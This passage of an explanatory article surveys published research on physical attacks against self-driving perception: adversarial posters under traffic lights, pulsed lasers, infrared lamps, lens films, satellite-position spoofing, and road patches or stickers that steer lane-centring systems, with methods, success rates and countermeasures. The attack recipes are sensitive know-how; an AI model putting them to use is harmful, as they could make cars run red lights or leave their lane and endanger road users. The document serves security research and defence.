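However, the mobile light looked larger in these pictures than the lights in the training data, and the detectors found it reliably only from more than 6 m away. A missing red light is therefore good evidence of an attack only within a range of about 4 m.

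The posters measured 45, 60 and 75 cm across, or 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the width of the light. The smallest failed to hide the red light as the distance increased. The other two worked about equally well at all the distances tested. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 60 cm square poster would be 60 pixels wide at 10 m but only 12 at 50 m. The test doesn't show whether a poster would still work at the distance where a car in city traffic starts to brake.

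In image files, a patch trained with the box term changed the label as intended, but once printed, it unexpectedly hid the red light without producing a green one. The researchers investigated with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. The patch trained without the box term had an area near its top that the detector strongly associated with green, while the patch trained with it did not.

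This suggests that the apparent change from red to green was at least partly two separate errors, in which the detector missed the real red light and detected a green one on the poster. The result is much the same for a car that relies on a single detector, but a car with a map might detect that the green light is in the wrong place. The green penalty shrank the green blobs on the poster and reduced the number of false light detections.

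### A car that drives itself

The harder test took place at Campus East, a closed site of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with about 2 km of road. A converted, self-driving Audi Q5 used ATLAS to read traffic lights. ATLAS ran a separate YOLO model on each of two camera streams and checked the models' bounding boxes against the map and earlier frames.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who knew the weights of the detector, a YOLOv8x model trained on DTLD, and trained their patches on photographs of three traffic lights at the site. Even so, ATLAS blocked most types of attack. It discarded detections of lights that didn't exist, and it marked lights that were no longer detected as "unknown". To change the car's decision, the poster had to produce a green label in roughly the right place, with the right symbol, over several frames.

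Adding the box and green terms did not make the attacks on ATLAS succeed. The patches for this test looked more like traffic lights than those trained only on the datasets. ATLAS accepts small differences between a detected box and the position on the map, so a false green light near the top of the poster might have been accepted as the real one. Pavlitska and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

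They tried posters of 40, 60 and 80 cm, and the largest worked best. They consider anything larger unrealistic for an attack.

Under a bright, clear sky, the posters slightly lowered the system's confidence but never made it read red as green. Under an overcast sky, they sometimes did. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) provides some support for this pattern. For that study, researchers photographed 30 printed patches under five levels of light, and the attacks weakened as the light got brighter.

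The poster may have failed in bright sun because strong light changes how bright and saturated the printed colours look to the camera. A digital attack avoids this problem because the attacker adds the perturbation after the camera has taken the picture. This might be why bright scenes helped the student's FGSM attack on Apollo but not the poster.

When the attack did work, its effect depended on the distance to the light:

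| Distance to the light | What ATLAS reported for the red light | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Green | Kept its speed and ran the red light |
| Below 7 m | At times, rapid switching between red and green | Alternated between keeping its speed and braking hard |
| Below 2 m | Red | Stopped past the stop line, inside the junction |

The correct reading at the end came too late to help. A car braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, needs about 4 m to stop from 30 km/h and 12 m from 50 km/h, excluding any delay before the brakes engage. In the middle range, the car also endangered anyone behind it by repeatedly braking hard and then releasing the brakes.

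When several traffic lights applied to the car, a poster under one had no effect on its driving, because ATLAS also read the other lights and their correct red overrode the false green. An attacker would presumably need a poster under every light the car uses, including any that hang above the road. In the tests on image files, every light had its own patch if there was room for one, so the failure of a single poster doesn't prove that a full set would fail.

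### What the road test did not measure

The road test shows that a poster can make a self-driving car run a red light, but not how likely this is. Pavlitska and colleagues don't give a success rate, the number of drives or the car's speed. The distances are also unclear, because they say the car was between 1 and 7 m from the light but report switching below 7 m and more reliable errors at "medium distances", which must be further away. With the mobile traffic light, they judged success by looking at the detector's output and didn't count failures.

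They report no comparison with an ordinary poster either. This control matters because any large coloured board below a traffic light might confuse a detector a little. In tests by Thys and colleagues, even a patch of random noise hid some people from YOLOv2.

The study also leaves open whether an attacker could make a working poster without access to the car's software. The researchers trained their patches with full knowledge of the detector and didn't try them on an unknown one. Two patch attacks from April 2026 address this problem, but they aim to hide objects. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents AdvAD, which makes detectors miss objects that matter for safety. AdvAD varies the training images to imitate different physical conditions, and its designers also wanted the patches to work on different detectors.

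*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) presents TriPatch, an attack that lowers a detector's confidence, pushes its boxes out of position, and disrupts non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. TriPatch had a higher success rate than earlier attacks on several pedestrian detectors. But a poster that makes a red light read as green needs the detector to put a confident box in the right place, so an attacker would have to reverse TriPatch's first two goals.

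## Can light beams or a false position make a car misread a signal?

A poster attack requires someone to hang the poster at the junction beforehand, and the posters that Pavlitska and colleagues tested failed under a bright sky. An attacker can also shine light into the camera while it takes the picture. In trials with a moving car, Yan and colleagues used a roadside laser to make software read a red light as green in 16 of 38 attempts. Other researchers have produced false readings with infrared lamps, a coloured film on the lens, and a falsified satellite position that makes the car look in the wrong part of the image.

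### How a flash becomes a stripe

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter. The sensor can't read out all its rows of pixels at once, so each row starts and ends its exposure slightly later than the row above it. Fast-moving objects therefore look slanted in the image. A global shutter exposes every row at the same time, but it makes the camera more expensive.

Suppose a sensor has 1,000 rows, starts a new row every 0.03 milliseconds and exposes each row for 1 millisecond. About 33 rows are then collecting light at any moment, so a very short flash brightens a horizontal stripe covering about 3% of the image's height. If the exposure lasted 10 milliseconds, the same flash would brighten about 333 rows, or a third of the image, but the stripe would be fainter because each row would also collect more ordinary light.

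In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) lit traffic signs with a lamp that flickered too fast for people to notice. With short camera exposures, they could make a classifier report a wrong sign of their choice. At the longest exposure they tested, the attack failed at every distance. But cars usually need short exposures to avoid motion blur, so Guo and colleagues don't expect this limit to stop an attacker.

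### Laying a stripe over a traffic light

A strong laser simply blinds a camera, and a weaker, steady beam tints the whole image. To change the colour of one traffic light, Yan and colleagues pulsed the beam so that it arrived only while the sensor was exposing the rows that contained the light. In their model, the laser adds to each of a pixel's three colour values, up to the maximum:

new value = min(original value + laser's contribution, 255)

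A green laser mainly raises the green values in the camera image. When the traffic light is red, its unlit green lamp can then look lit, while the red lamp shifts towards yellow or white.

The stripe must also leave the traffic light detectable. A stripe that covered only part of the light sharply lowered the detector's confidence, probably because it broke up the outline. A stripe just wide enough to cover the whole light had little effect, but a much wider one also lowered the confidence.

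The right strength for the beam also varied with the traffic light and the background, so Yan and colleagues simulated the laser on photographs of the target before attacking it. With this preparation, they made a green light register as red in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 6 of 20 for a volunteer who guessed the settings.

For their main test, they set up real lasers and a traffic light on a rooftop. They used five cameras and two recognition systems: Apollo and a model built for a traffic-light competition called the Nexar challenge. These are the averages over the five cameras:

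| System | Red read as green | Red light not detected | Green read as red | Green light not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 20% | 33% | 42% | 36% |
| Nexar model | 21% | 48% | 66% | 33% |

Yan and colleagues report best average success rates of 30% for red-to-green attacks and 86.25% for green-to-red. Both come from the camera with the sensor they believe Tesla uses.

These results suggest that stopping a car is much easier than making it run a red light. Attacks on a red light more often made the system miss the light than read it as green, and Apollo stops the car when that happens. For an attacker who wants to block traffic, making the system miss a green light may work as well as making it read the light as red. Almost every attack on a green light in the Nexar model did one or the other.

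### Hitting a moving camera

On the road, the attacker has to keep the beam on a small lens and the stripe on the traffic light while both move. Yan and colleagues tested the parts of this problem separately.

In the first driving tests, the laser was inside the car, which made aiming easy, and the car drove towards or away from a traffic light at 5 to 20 km/h. The attack changed the detected colour over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials. In the best cases, the false colour lasted for more than a second.

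Next, a researcher stood at the roadside, 40 to 80 m from the car, and aimed the laser by hand. The beam stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 trials, but the software read the wrong colour in only 25. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to unsteady aiming and expect an automatic system to do better. They worked in an enclosed field because this kind of laser can injure the eyes of people in the car.

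They tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where they replayed their best results as the colour of a virtual traffic light. Apollo began to brake or move off within half a second of a colour change. In some runs it drove through a red light and hit other traffic, or stopped in the middle of the junction. Because they chose the best results, the simulation shows what a successful attack can do, but not how often one would succeed.

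Timing the laser is harder than aiming it. If the pulses don't match the camera's frame rate, the stripe drifts up or down the image. Even if the rates match, the attacker doesn't know when each frame begins, and so can't tell where the stripe will land. Yan and colleagues suggest letting the stripe drift slowly, so that by chance it covers the traffic light for a few seconds.

Guo and colleagues got around this timing problem in their attack on traffic signs by fitting the victim's car with a sensor that detected the start of each camera frame. They could then choose what the car mistook the sign for, with a success rate of up to 97%. Without the sensor, they could still cause a steady error in up to 94% of frames, but couldn't choose which error. Fitting the sensor requires contact with the car, which the attack otherwise doesn't need.

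Nobody has firmly established why green lights were easier to change on the rooftop. Yan and colleagues offer one clue from an example in which they varied only the strength of the beam. Green turned to red over a continuous range of strengths, but red turned to green only at scattered strengths. A small error in strength could therefore make a red-to-green attack fail.

The roadside trials showed the opposite pattern, with red becoming green in 42% of attempts and green becoming red in 18%. The asymmetry may therefore depend on the camera, traffic light and surroundings.

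### Changing the shutter

Yan and colleagues propose two changes to the rolling shutter. The camera could expose its rows in a random order, which would scatter the stripe across the whole image as thin lines. Or it could start each frame at a random row, so the stripe would change position between frames and cover the traffic light only occasionally. They simulated the random order on an image and it broke up the stripe, but they built neither shutter. A random order would also give fast-moving objects ragged edges, since neighbouring rows would record different moments.

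A global shutter would prevent stripes, because a pulse would tint the whole image. An attacker could still blind the camera or make the detector miss the traffic light, but changing only the colour would be harder, since wide bands of laser light disrupt detection.

### Four other routes

Other attacks don't require tracking a moving lens. In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) aimed a laser at the traffic light itself. In *I Can See the Light*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) used infrared lamps, which cameras can detect but people can't see. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021) stuck a coloured film on the lens. Tang and colleagues gave the car a false position.

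| Route | What the attacker has to reach | Test setting | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser into the camera | A clear line to a moving car's lens | Rooftop, enclosed field and simulator | Different shutter, simulated only |
| Laser into the traffic light | A clear line to the light | Indoors | Infrared filter for invisible beams; check for two lit lamps, untested |
| Infrared lamps | A traffic light, or a place for a fake one | Tesla Model 3 and a small model light, mainly at night | Infrared filter, or a software check of reflections |
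| Coloured film | The camera lens | Tesla Model X | None tested |
| False position | The car's satellite receiver, by radio | Simulator | Position check against other sensors, untested here |

### Making an unlit lamp glow

Many older traffic lights have an incandescent bulb behind each coloured lens and a reflector behind the bulb. When a laser shines through the lens, the reflector scatters the beam and the unlit lamp seems to glow. The traffic light doesn't move, so the attacker can aim once and ignore the timing of the car's camera shutter.

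Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested Apollo, a model they trained on the LISA dataset, and Autoware, an open-source driving platform. They lit up the green lamp with a laser while the red one was on. Apollo read the signal as green whether the laser was visible or infrared, but the LISA model did so only with infrared. Autoware never read red as green, though it often read green as a type of red signal.

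Infrared light passes through all three lenses of a traffic light and looks magenta to a camera without an infrared filter. Yet when the researchers shone it into the green lamp of a switched-off traffic light, Apollo and the LISA model classified the signal as green. They must therefore rely partly on which lamp appears lit, not just on its colour.

Apollo was also an exception to the asymmetry that Yan and colleagues found. With infrared, Bhupathiraju and colleagues could make it read a red light as green, but not a green light as red. This makes it more likely that the easier direction depends on the model.

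In the study's only test with a moving camera, the camera went from 20 m to 5 m from the traffic light at 2.6 km/h, a slow walking pace. The infrared attack made the LISA model read red as green in 86% of frames and green as red in 100%. The attack also worked with a stationary camera and the laser 25 m from the traffic light.

It is unclear whether this would work outdoors. The room was lit at 110 lux, while direct sunlight usually exceeds 100,000. Bhupathiraju and colleagues say the laser's power might have to rise in proportion, which would mean about a thousand times as much in direct sun. They also tested only incandescent signals. LED signals, which are gradually replacing them, use an array of small lamps instead of a single bulb.

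An infrared filter would block the invisible version of the attack but not the visible one. The researchers also suggest that a car could look for two lamps lit at once, which is unusual in a working signal. This check would have to allow for countries where red and yellow appear together just before green.

### A red signal that the driver can't see

The silicon in a camera sensor responds to infrared as well as visible light, and the camera shows infrared as magenta, which is close to red. Wang and colleagues put infrared lamps into a scaled-down traffic light and placed it in front of a Tesla Model 3. Although the driver saw no light, the car's display showed a red traffic light and, when the lamps were bright enough, a line where the car should stop.

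This worked from up to about 10 m away. The car accepted the model despite its size, but classified it as an obstacle when the model stood too low. Wang and colleagues worked mainly at night because sunlight also contains infrared, which made the results unpredictable. They report what the display showed but not whether the car braked.

The infrared attack adds a false red signal, so the likely harm is an unexpected stop. It also makes it harder for a driver to supervise a Level 2 car, because a driver who sees no red light has no warning before the car reacts. When Wang and colleagues showed 200 people infrared lamps, seven could see the shorter wavelengths and nobody could see the longer ones.

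An infrared filter on the camera would stop this attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would add 10% to 15% to the price of each camera, but they used retail prices, and a carmaker would probably pay less. The more serious drawback is that the filter would block infrared from headlights, street lamps and the moon, which improves the camera's images at night. A filter also changes the colours in the image, so engineers would have to recalibrate the system.

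They therefore built a software detector that looks for reflections. A visible red light leaves a reddish patch on the road, but the road absorbs most infrared. If the software finds a red light without a matching reflection, it warns the driver.

The detector had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.82, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real light 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The steps that found light sources and excluded misleading surfaces each scored 0.99. Matching lights to reflections was the weak point, because other lights also shine on the road at night. With an AUC of 0.82, the detector would either miss many attacks or raise many false alarms, so it is a poor substitute for a filter.

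### A film on the lens

Zolfi and colleagues placed a plain cyan film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X, and the car's display showed a red light as green. They approximate the effect of a film by mixing two colours, where α is the film's opacity:

new colour = (1 − α) × original colour + α × film's colour

For example, a red lamp might have a red value of 230, a green value of 40 and a blue value of 30. A cyan film has no red and the maximum of 255 for green and blue. If α is 0.5, the lamp's values become about 115, 148 and 143, so green is now higher than red.

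The film needs no aiming or timing, and it affects every traffic light the car meets. But the attacker has to touch the camera, for example before the manufacturer installs it. Zolfi and colleagues present the Tesla result as a demonstration and give no success rate.

A plain film on the lens also spoils the rest of the image. In a laboratory test, researchers pointed a webcam at driving videos on a screen and ran YOLOv5 on the webcam's footage. With a cyan film on the lens, the detector missed 99% of stop signs and 82% of other objects. If a car suddenly stops detecting most of its surroundings, that is good evidence of a fault.

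To make the film less disruptive, Zolfi and colleagues optimised a pattern of eight blurred, coloured spots, using a loss function that rewarded hiding stop signs and penalised affecting other objects. The printed version hid 42% of stop signs and 22% of other objects, compared with 21% and 19% for random spots. They did not try to change the colour of a traffic light this way, so nobody knows whether an attacker could do so without disrupting the rest of the scene.

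They suggest anomaly detection and active sensor checks as future work on countermeasures. A plain film should be fairly easy to detect because it gives everything the same tint, but the spots would probably be harder.

### The right colour from the wrong light

Tang and colleagues falsified the car's estimated position and left the image unchanged. Apollo uses that position to set its region of interest, so a false position moves the region. The networks may then find a different traffic light and read its colour correctly.

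Civilian satellite navigation signals carry no proof of who sent them, so an attacker can broadcast false ones. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker follows the car and shifts its apparent position to one side. With the earlier example camera (focal length 1,000 pixels), a 1 m sideways error moves the region for a traffic light 25 m ahead by 40 pixels. A 1 m error along the road would move it by only a few pixels.

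They tested this on a simulated road with a red light at the first junction and a green one at the next. If the shift was too small, Apollo still found the red light and stopped. If it was too large, the region contained no traffic light, and Apollo also stopped. With a shift between these, the region left out the red light but included the green one further away, and the car drove through the first junction.

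The attack also had to start at the right moment. If it started too early, the car steered to correct its false position and could leave the road before the junction. If it started too late, Apollo had already decided to stop. At the best setting, the car ran the red light in all five runs. Tang and colleagues could also make the car stop at a green light every time, which was easier because they only had to move the region away from all traffic lights.

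These perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The researchers changed the position data in software instead of broadcasting radio signals, and they tried many settings to find the best ones. To make the car run a red light, they also needed a green light further down the road. Most importantly, they set Apollo to rely on satellite positioning alone, while most Level 4 cars combine it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

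Combining satellite positioning with lidar provides a check, because a false satellite position will disagree with the lidar's measurements of the surroundings. However, Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which false satellite signals moved such a combined position by as much as 10 m. They did not test whether an attacker could control that error precisely enough to move the region onto a chosen traffic light.

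## How can marks on the road steer a car out of its lane?

Automated lane centring continuously steers by the lane lines it detects. Researchers have misled it with two kinds of marking. One is a large patch that looks like a dirty road repair and makes the lane-detection network output bent lane lines. The other is a thin stripe or painted line that the network labels as a lane line. In simulations, the patch steered a car to the edge of its lane in less than a second on average. On a real road, small stickers led a Tesla into the oncoming lane.

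### How long it takes to leave a lane

Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a false lane line turns it 1° away from the road's direction. It then moves sideways at 30 × sin 1°, or about 0.52 m/s. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m of room on each side, so it crosses the line after about 1.7 seconds.

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to prevent this. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an average driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, with 1.75 to recognise a hazard and 0.75 to act. By then, the car in the example has moved 1.3 m sideways and is 0.4 m into the next lane. *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites shorter reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events, which would leave a driver about 0.4 seconds to straighten the car.

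Both estimates come from ordinary driving, and drivers who are only supervising the system may react more slowly. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that happened 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working.

The researchers count an attack as successful if the car touches the lane line within 2.5 seconds. A Toyota RAV4, measured with its mirrors, has to drift 0.735 m sideways to do this in a highway lane and 0.285 m in a narrower local one. The success rates therefore measure how often a car begins to leave its lane, not how often it crashes.

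### Making a pattern that looks like dirt

Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot, the open-source driver-assistance system. It was a white-box attack, and they also assumed that the attacker had recorded a normal drive along the target road. Their patch has the colour of asphalt with a pattern of pale stains on top. Four rules keep the pattern inconspicuous:

- It contains only shades of grey and can only brighten the asphalt colour, as dust and white stains do.
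- It must stay darker than the real lane lines.
- If the patch covers a lane line, the attacker redraws the line in the same place.
- Only a fixed share of the pixels, half in the main tests, may differ from the asphalt colour.

The third rule makes the attack harder, because the correct lane lines remain visible to the network as well as the driver.

Sato and colleagues optimise the marks to bend the path halfway between the detected left and right lane lines. OpenPilot's controller tries to follow this path, so bending it turns the car. The attack doesn't target the steering angle directly because the controller calculates that angle in steps that the attacker can't easily differentiate, which leaves no usable gradient from the steering back to the pixels.

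The software describes the path as a curve. In a simple case, the curve is y = a + b·d + c·d², where d is the distance ahead and y is the sideways position. Its slope at distance d is b + 2c·d. The attack adds up the slopes at many distances and in many images, and looks for a pattern that makes the total as large as possible. In simplified form, it minimises

loss = −(sum of the slopes towards the chosen side) + λ · (amount of brightening)

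A bend of c = 0.001 moves a straight path 0.4 m to the side at 20 m ahead and 1.6 m at 40 m. A larger λ produces a fainter pattern.

### Every steering error changes the next image

One wrong image has almost no effect on the car. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering wheel can turn, so the wheel can turn at most 1.25° before the next image arrives. At 72 km/h, this shifts the car sideways at most 0.3 mm.

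The errors build on each other, though. Each misread image adds to the steering angle, which changes the car's heading and then its position. If every image turned the wheel as far as the limit allows, the car's sideways distance would grow roughly with the cube of the number of images, reaching about 0.8 m after 20 images, or one second.

The pattern therefore has to work in many images in a row, and the camera takes each of them from a position that depends on the earlier errors. The attacker's recording doesn't contain these views, because the car that made it stayed in its lane. Sato and colleagues generate them as follows:

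1. Convert a recorded image to a bird's-eye view and insert the patch at its place on the road.
2. Shift and rotate the view to match the position that the attacked car would have reached.
3. Convert the view back to the camera's perspective and run OpenPilot's lane detector and controller on it.
4. Put the resulting steering angle into a motion model, a set of equations that predicts the car's next position from its speed, steering and dimensions.
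5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the rest of the recording.
6. Compute the gradient for each image, average the gradients in the bird's-eye view, adjust the patch, and remove any change that breaks the rules for dirt.

The software repeats all six steps until the simulated car strays far enough. The last step resembles PGD, but it limits the patch to plausible dirt patterns instead of capping each pixel's change at ε. The researchers also add small random errors to the predicted positions and blur the patch, so that the attack doesn't depend on a perfect prediction.

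To measure how much the motion model contributes, the researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. The first, expectation over transformation, varied the position and angle of the patch around a single image but did not predict how the car would move. The second was a straight white line. They tried every line between points spaced 20 cm apart along the two ends of the marked area, and kept the best one.

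| Length of the marked area | Dirty patch with motion model | Patch optimised on one image | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The motion model made a large difference, especially for short patches. But even a 12 m patch is about as long as a bus, so this attack needs a far larger object than a poster under a traffic light.

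### Results on OpenPilot

For the main test, Sato and colleagues took 40 ten-second clips of drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They attacked each clip twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right, which gave 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long.

The attack on OpenPilot 0.7.0 succeeded in 97.5% of the scenarios with the faintest pattern, and in all of them with two patterns that were easier to see. The car reached the lane line in about 0.9 seconds on average, measured from 7 m before the patch. That average includes the local roads, where the car had less than half as far to go.

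The patch also worked when the car did not move exactly as predicted. The success rate was 95% when the car's positions differed by 1 m on average from those used to design the patch. It was at least 88% when the car started close to either edge of its lane.

Patches designed for two older versions of OpenPilot, 0.6.6 and 0.5.9, which use different networks, succeeded in 90% and 100% of scenarios. A patch designed for one version worked on another 63% of the time on average, so a software update would weaken an existing patch but might not disable it. Five simple image filters stopped the attack only when they also disrupted normal driving.

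All these results come from recorded images with a patch inserted by software. The researchers had no private test track and could not lay a patch on a public road, so they tested the remaining parts of the attack separately.

Researchers printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. The patch made the system steer 24.5° to the left, close to the intended 23.4°. Without it, the system steered 0.9° to the right. The steering stayed between 20° and 25° to the left in 12 lighting conditions. The brightest was 1,210 lux, similar to a cloudy midday. The test provides little evidence of how the patch would perform in direct sunlight, which is about a hundred times brighter and in which the traffic-light posters failed.

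In a driving simulator, a patch on the road made OpenPilot 0.6.6 hit a concrete barrier on a highway and an oncoming truck on a local road. The car crashed in every run, with ten runs from each of 18 starting positions. The patch was 70 m long, about twice the length of those in the main test, and the car started 50 or 100 m before it.

The researchers installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 45 km/h along a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They replaced the lane detector's output with false lane lines recorded in the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with false lines and in none of the ten without them.

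This experiment tested whether the car's other safety functions would make up for a fooled lane detector. The lane departure warning did not sound, because it relies on the same detector. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before the impact, too late for a driver to respond. The automatic emergency brake never engaged. The researchers think Toyota set it to brake only when a collision is almost certain, to avoid false alarms. Cardboard also reflects radar weakly, so the brake might respond better to a truck or a concrete barrier.

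### Would a driver notice the patch?

Sato and colleagues asked 100 people online to imagine supervising a car with lane centring. They saw a series of pictures showing the view from the driver's seat as the car approached a patch, and said for each one whether they would take over the steering.

When shown the picture taken 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, fewer than 15% of participants would have taken over for either of the two fainter patterns, about the same as for a patch with no pattern. Even one second before, fewer than 25% would have taken over for the most visible pattern.

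The study suggests that people don't see a dirty road repair as a reason to take over. It can't show how they would react once the car began to swerve, because participants saw still pictures. The researchers also accepted only participants who would not have taken over on the unaltered road, which excluded the most cautious people.

### Stickers that a Tesla followed

The earliest of these attacks on a production car came from Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent. The lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road made a Tesla enter the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues, some of them from the lab, later explained how they chose the marks.

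The researchers attacked a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. They did not have the source code of its lane detector and could not compute gradients, so the attack was black-box. But they owned the car, and by analysing its software they found where its graphics processor stored the camera image and the finished lane map. They could then replace the camera image with an altered one and read the resulting lane map. This gave them an unusually detailed view of the output for a black-box attack, because the map contained a confidence value for every pixel.

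Jing and colleagues described each mark by a few numbers, such as its length, width, position and brightness. They used the camera's geometry to calculate which pixels a mark of that size and position would cover, so that they could recreate any successful mark on a real road. They then gave each mark a score:

score = visibility of the false lane in the output / visibility of the mark in the camera image

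The numerator is the sum of the network's confidence values along the false lane, and the denominator is the total brightness that the mark adds across all its pixels. A mark that produces no false lane scores zero.

Of the five search methods compared, particle swarm optimisation found the best marks. It starts with a group of random candidate marks. In each round, every candidate moves partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the group's best. The method needs only a score for each candidate, not gradients.

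In one image, the search found a mark 1 cm wide and only 12 levels brighter than the ground around it, on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding this mark made the network detect a clear lane where it had detected none. Long, narrow marks worked best. The best marks scored above 560 on clean ground but 108 on dirty ground, where a mark had to be brighter to have an effect.

Jing and colleagues conclude that the network was too sensitive. A less sensitive network would be harder to fool this way, but it might also miss real lines that are worn or dirty.

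They then put white stickers on a road. The car's lane detector picked up the false lane in both bright and dark surroundings. At a crossroads where the real lane lines ended, the car was steering itself at more than 40 km/h. It followed the false line 5.1 m to the left and continued in the oncoming lane.

According to Jing and colleagues, the swerve took only 0.918 seconds, too little time for a driver to react. This figure looks calculated rather than measured. A car travelling at 40 km/h and already pointing 30° away from the direction of the road needs exactly that long to move 5.1 m sideways. A real car has to turn first, so the driver probably had more time.

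The location also helped the attack. Sato and Chen point out that lane centring is generally not designed for junctions without lane lines, although the Tesla's system stayed on at this one. Where the road had real lane lines, a 12 m white line misled OpenPilot in only 3% of scenarios.

Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab that the attack was "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. It later confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the marks changed the car's behaviour, but did not mention a plan to fix the problem. Tesla's argument depends on drivers having enough time to take over, and in the example at 30 m/s, even a driver who reacts quickly has very little time.

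### Four lane detectors and a painted line

The attacks on OpenPilot and Tesla targeted different types of lane detector, so they can't show which type is easier to fool. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared one model from each of the four types. They connected each model to OpenPilot's steering controller and simulated 40 highway scenarios.

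The first attack tested was a dirty patch on the road, designed with full access to the model. The second used the same kind of patch, but with gradients estimated from queries. The third was a single painted white line, for which software searched for the best start, end and width without using gradients. An attack succeeded if the car moved at least 0.735 m in the chosen direction within 2.5 seconds.

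| Model | Type | Failures without an attack | Dirty patch, white-box | Dirty patch, black-box | White line, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Anchor-based | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| UltraFast | Row-wise | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| SCNN | Segmentation | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | Curve fitting | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

LaneATT and UltraFast were more vulnerable to the plain white line than to a patch designed with full knowledge of their weights. This is worrying because a line is much easier to make than a patch and requires no access to the weights.

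Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT reacts so strongly because it starts from a set of straight candidate lines, and a painted line may match one of them almost perfectly. In their later workshop paper, they add that UltraFast may rely too much on small areas of the image, while SCNN may take more account of the rest of the road. They did not test either explanation.

The column without an attack shows how often the simulated car strayed more than 0.735 m from the path of the human driver who made the recording. Sato and Chen attribute some of these failures to unsteady human driving and errors in the motion model. The lane-detection models were also trained on a different set of road images. Some of them were therefore unreliable even without an attack, and a well-tuned production system might do better.

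PolyLaneNet was the hardest model to fool, but its results may overstate its robustness. Its bias towards straight lines helps on highways, which are mostly straight. When Sato and Chen counted a deviation to either side as a success, lines designed for PolyLaneNet fooled it in 48% of scenarios, while lines designed for another model, LaneATT, fooled it in 90%. Effective lines against PolyLaneNet existed, but the search on PolyLaneNet itself had not found them, so a low attack success rate can simply mean that the attacker's search was weak.

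Tesla's Model S used segmentation and OpenPilot used curve fitting, the two types of lane detection that best resisted the painted line. Sato and Chen think the companies chose them carefully, but OpenPilot's developers may simply have needed a method that takes little computation.

### Accuracy and lateral deviation

Sato and Chen also measured the models' accuracy under attack on 30 TuSimple clips, attacking each to the left and to the right. With the white line, the results were:

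| Model | Accuracy with the white line | Scenarios in which the car left its lane |
|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN | 72% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | 68% | 30% |
| UltraFast | 58% | 83% |

Someone who chose a model by its accuracy under attack would pick LaneATT, which left its lane most often. UltraFast did badly on both measures, so Sato and Chen overstate the contrast when they call the two rankings completely opposite. The two sets of results also come from different roads.

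Accuracy can be misleading because it doesn't measure how an error affects the steering. If a model shifts both lane lines by slightly more than TuSimple's limit of 20 pixels at every point, its accuracy is zero, but the car only drives a little off centre as long as the lines are still parallel to the real ones. Another model might place 85% of the points correctly but bend the line closest to the car. The line still counts as found under TuSimple's rule, but the car may swerve.

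Sato and Chen define their alternative, end-to-end lateral deviation, as follows:

E2E-LD = the largest value of |L(t) − C(t)| for any time t between 0 and T

L(t) is the car's sideways position at time t, C(t) is the centre of the lane at that time, and T is the length of the test, set to one second. If the car is 0.1 m, 0.4 m and 0.3 m from the centre at three successive moments, its end-to-end lateral deviation is the largest of these, 0.4 m. Measuring it requires a closed-loop test, in which the model's output steers the car and so changes the next image.

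A test on 100 one-second highway clips measured how far a car strayed when steered by each of four lane-detection models, with and without a dirty patch on the road. Without the patch, the average deviation was similar for all four, at 0.18 to 0.21 m. With it, the average rose to 0.38 m for PolyLaneNet, 0.48 m for SCNN, 0.58 m for UltraFast and 0.72 m for LaneATT. PolyLaneNet's car strayed the least under attack, even though the model had the lowest F1 score of the four.

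Sato and Chen also checked, for each model, whether clips with higher accuracy had smaller deviations. Under attack, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.08. Even at −0.27, accuracy accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how far the car strayed, so accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of an attack.

Without an attack, the correlation between accuracy and lateral deviation was between −0.57 and −0.65. Lateral deviation measures an error, so a negative correlation normally means that the car drives better when accuracy is higher. The case against accuracy therefore depends on the results under attack, although Sato and Chen interpret this correlation as a sign that improving accuracy may have made driving worse.

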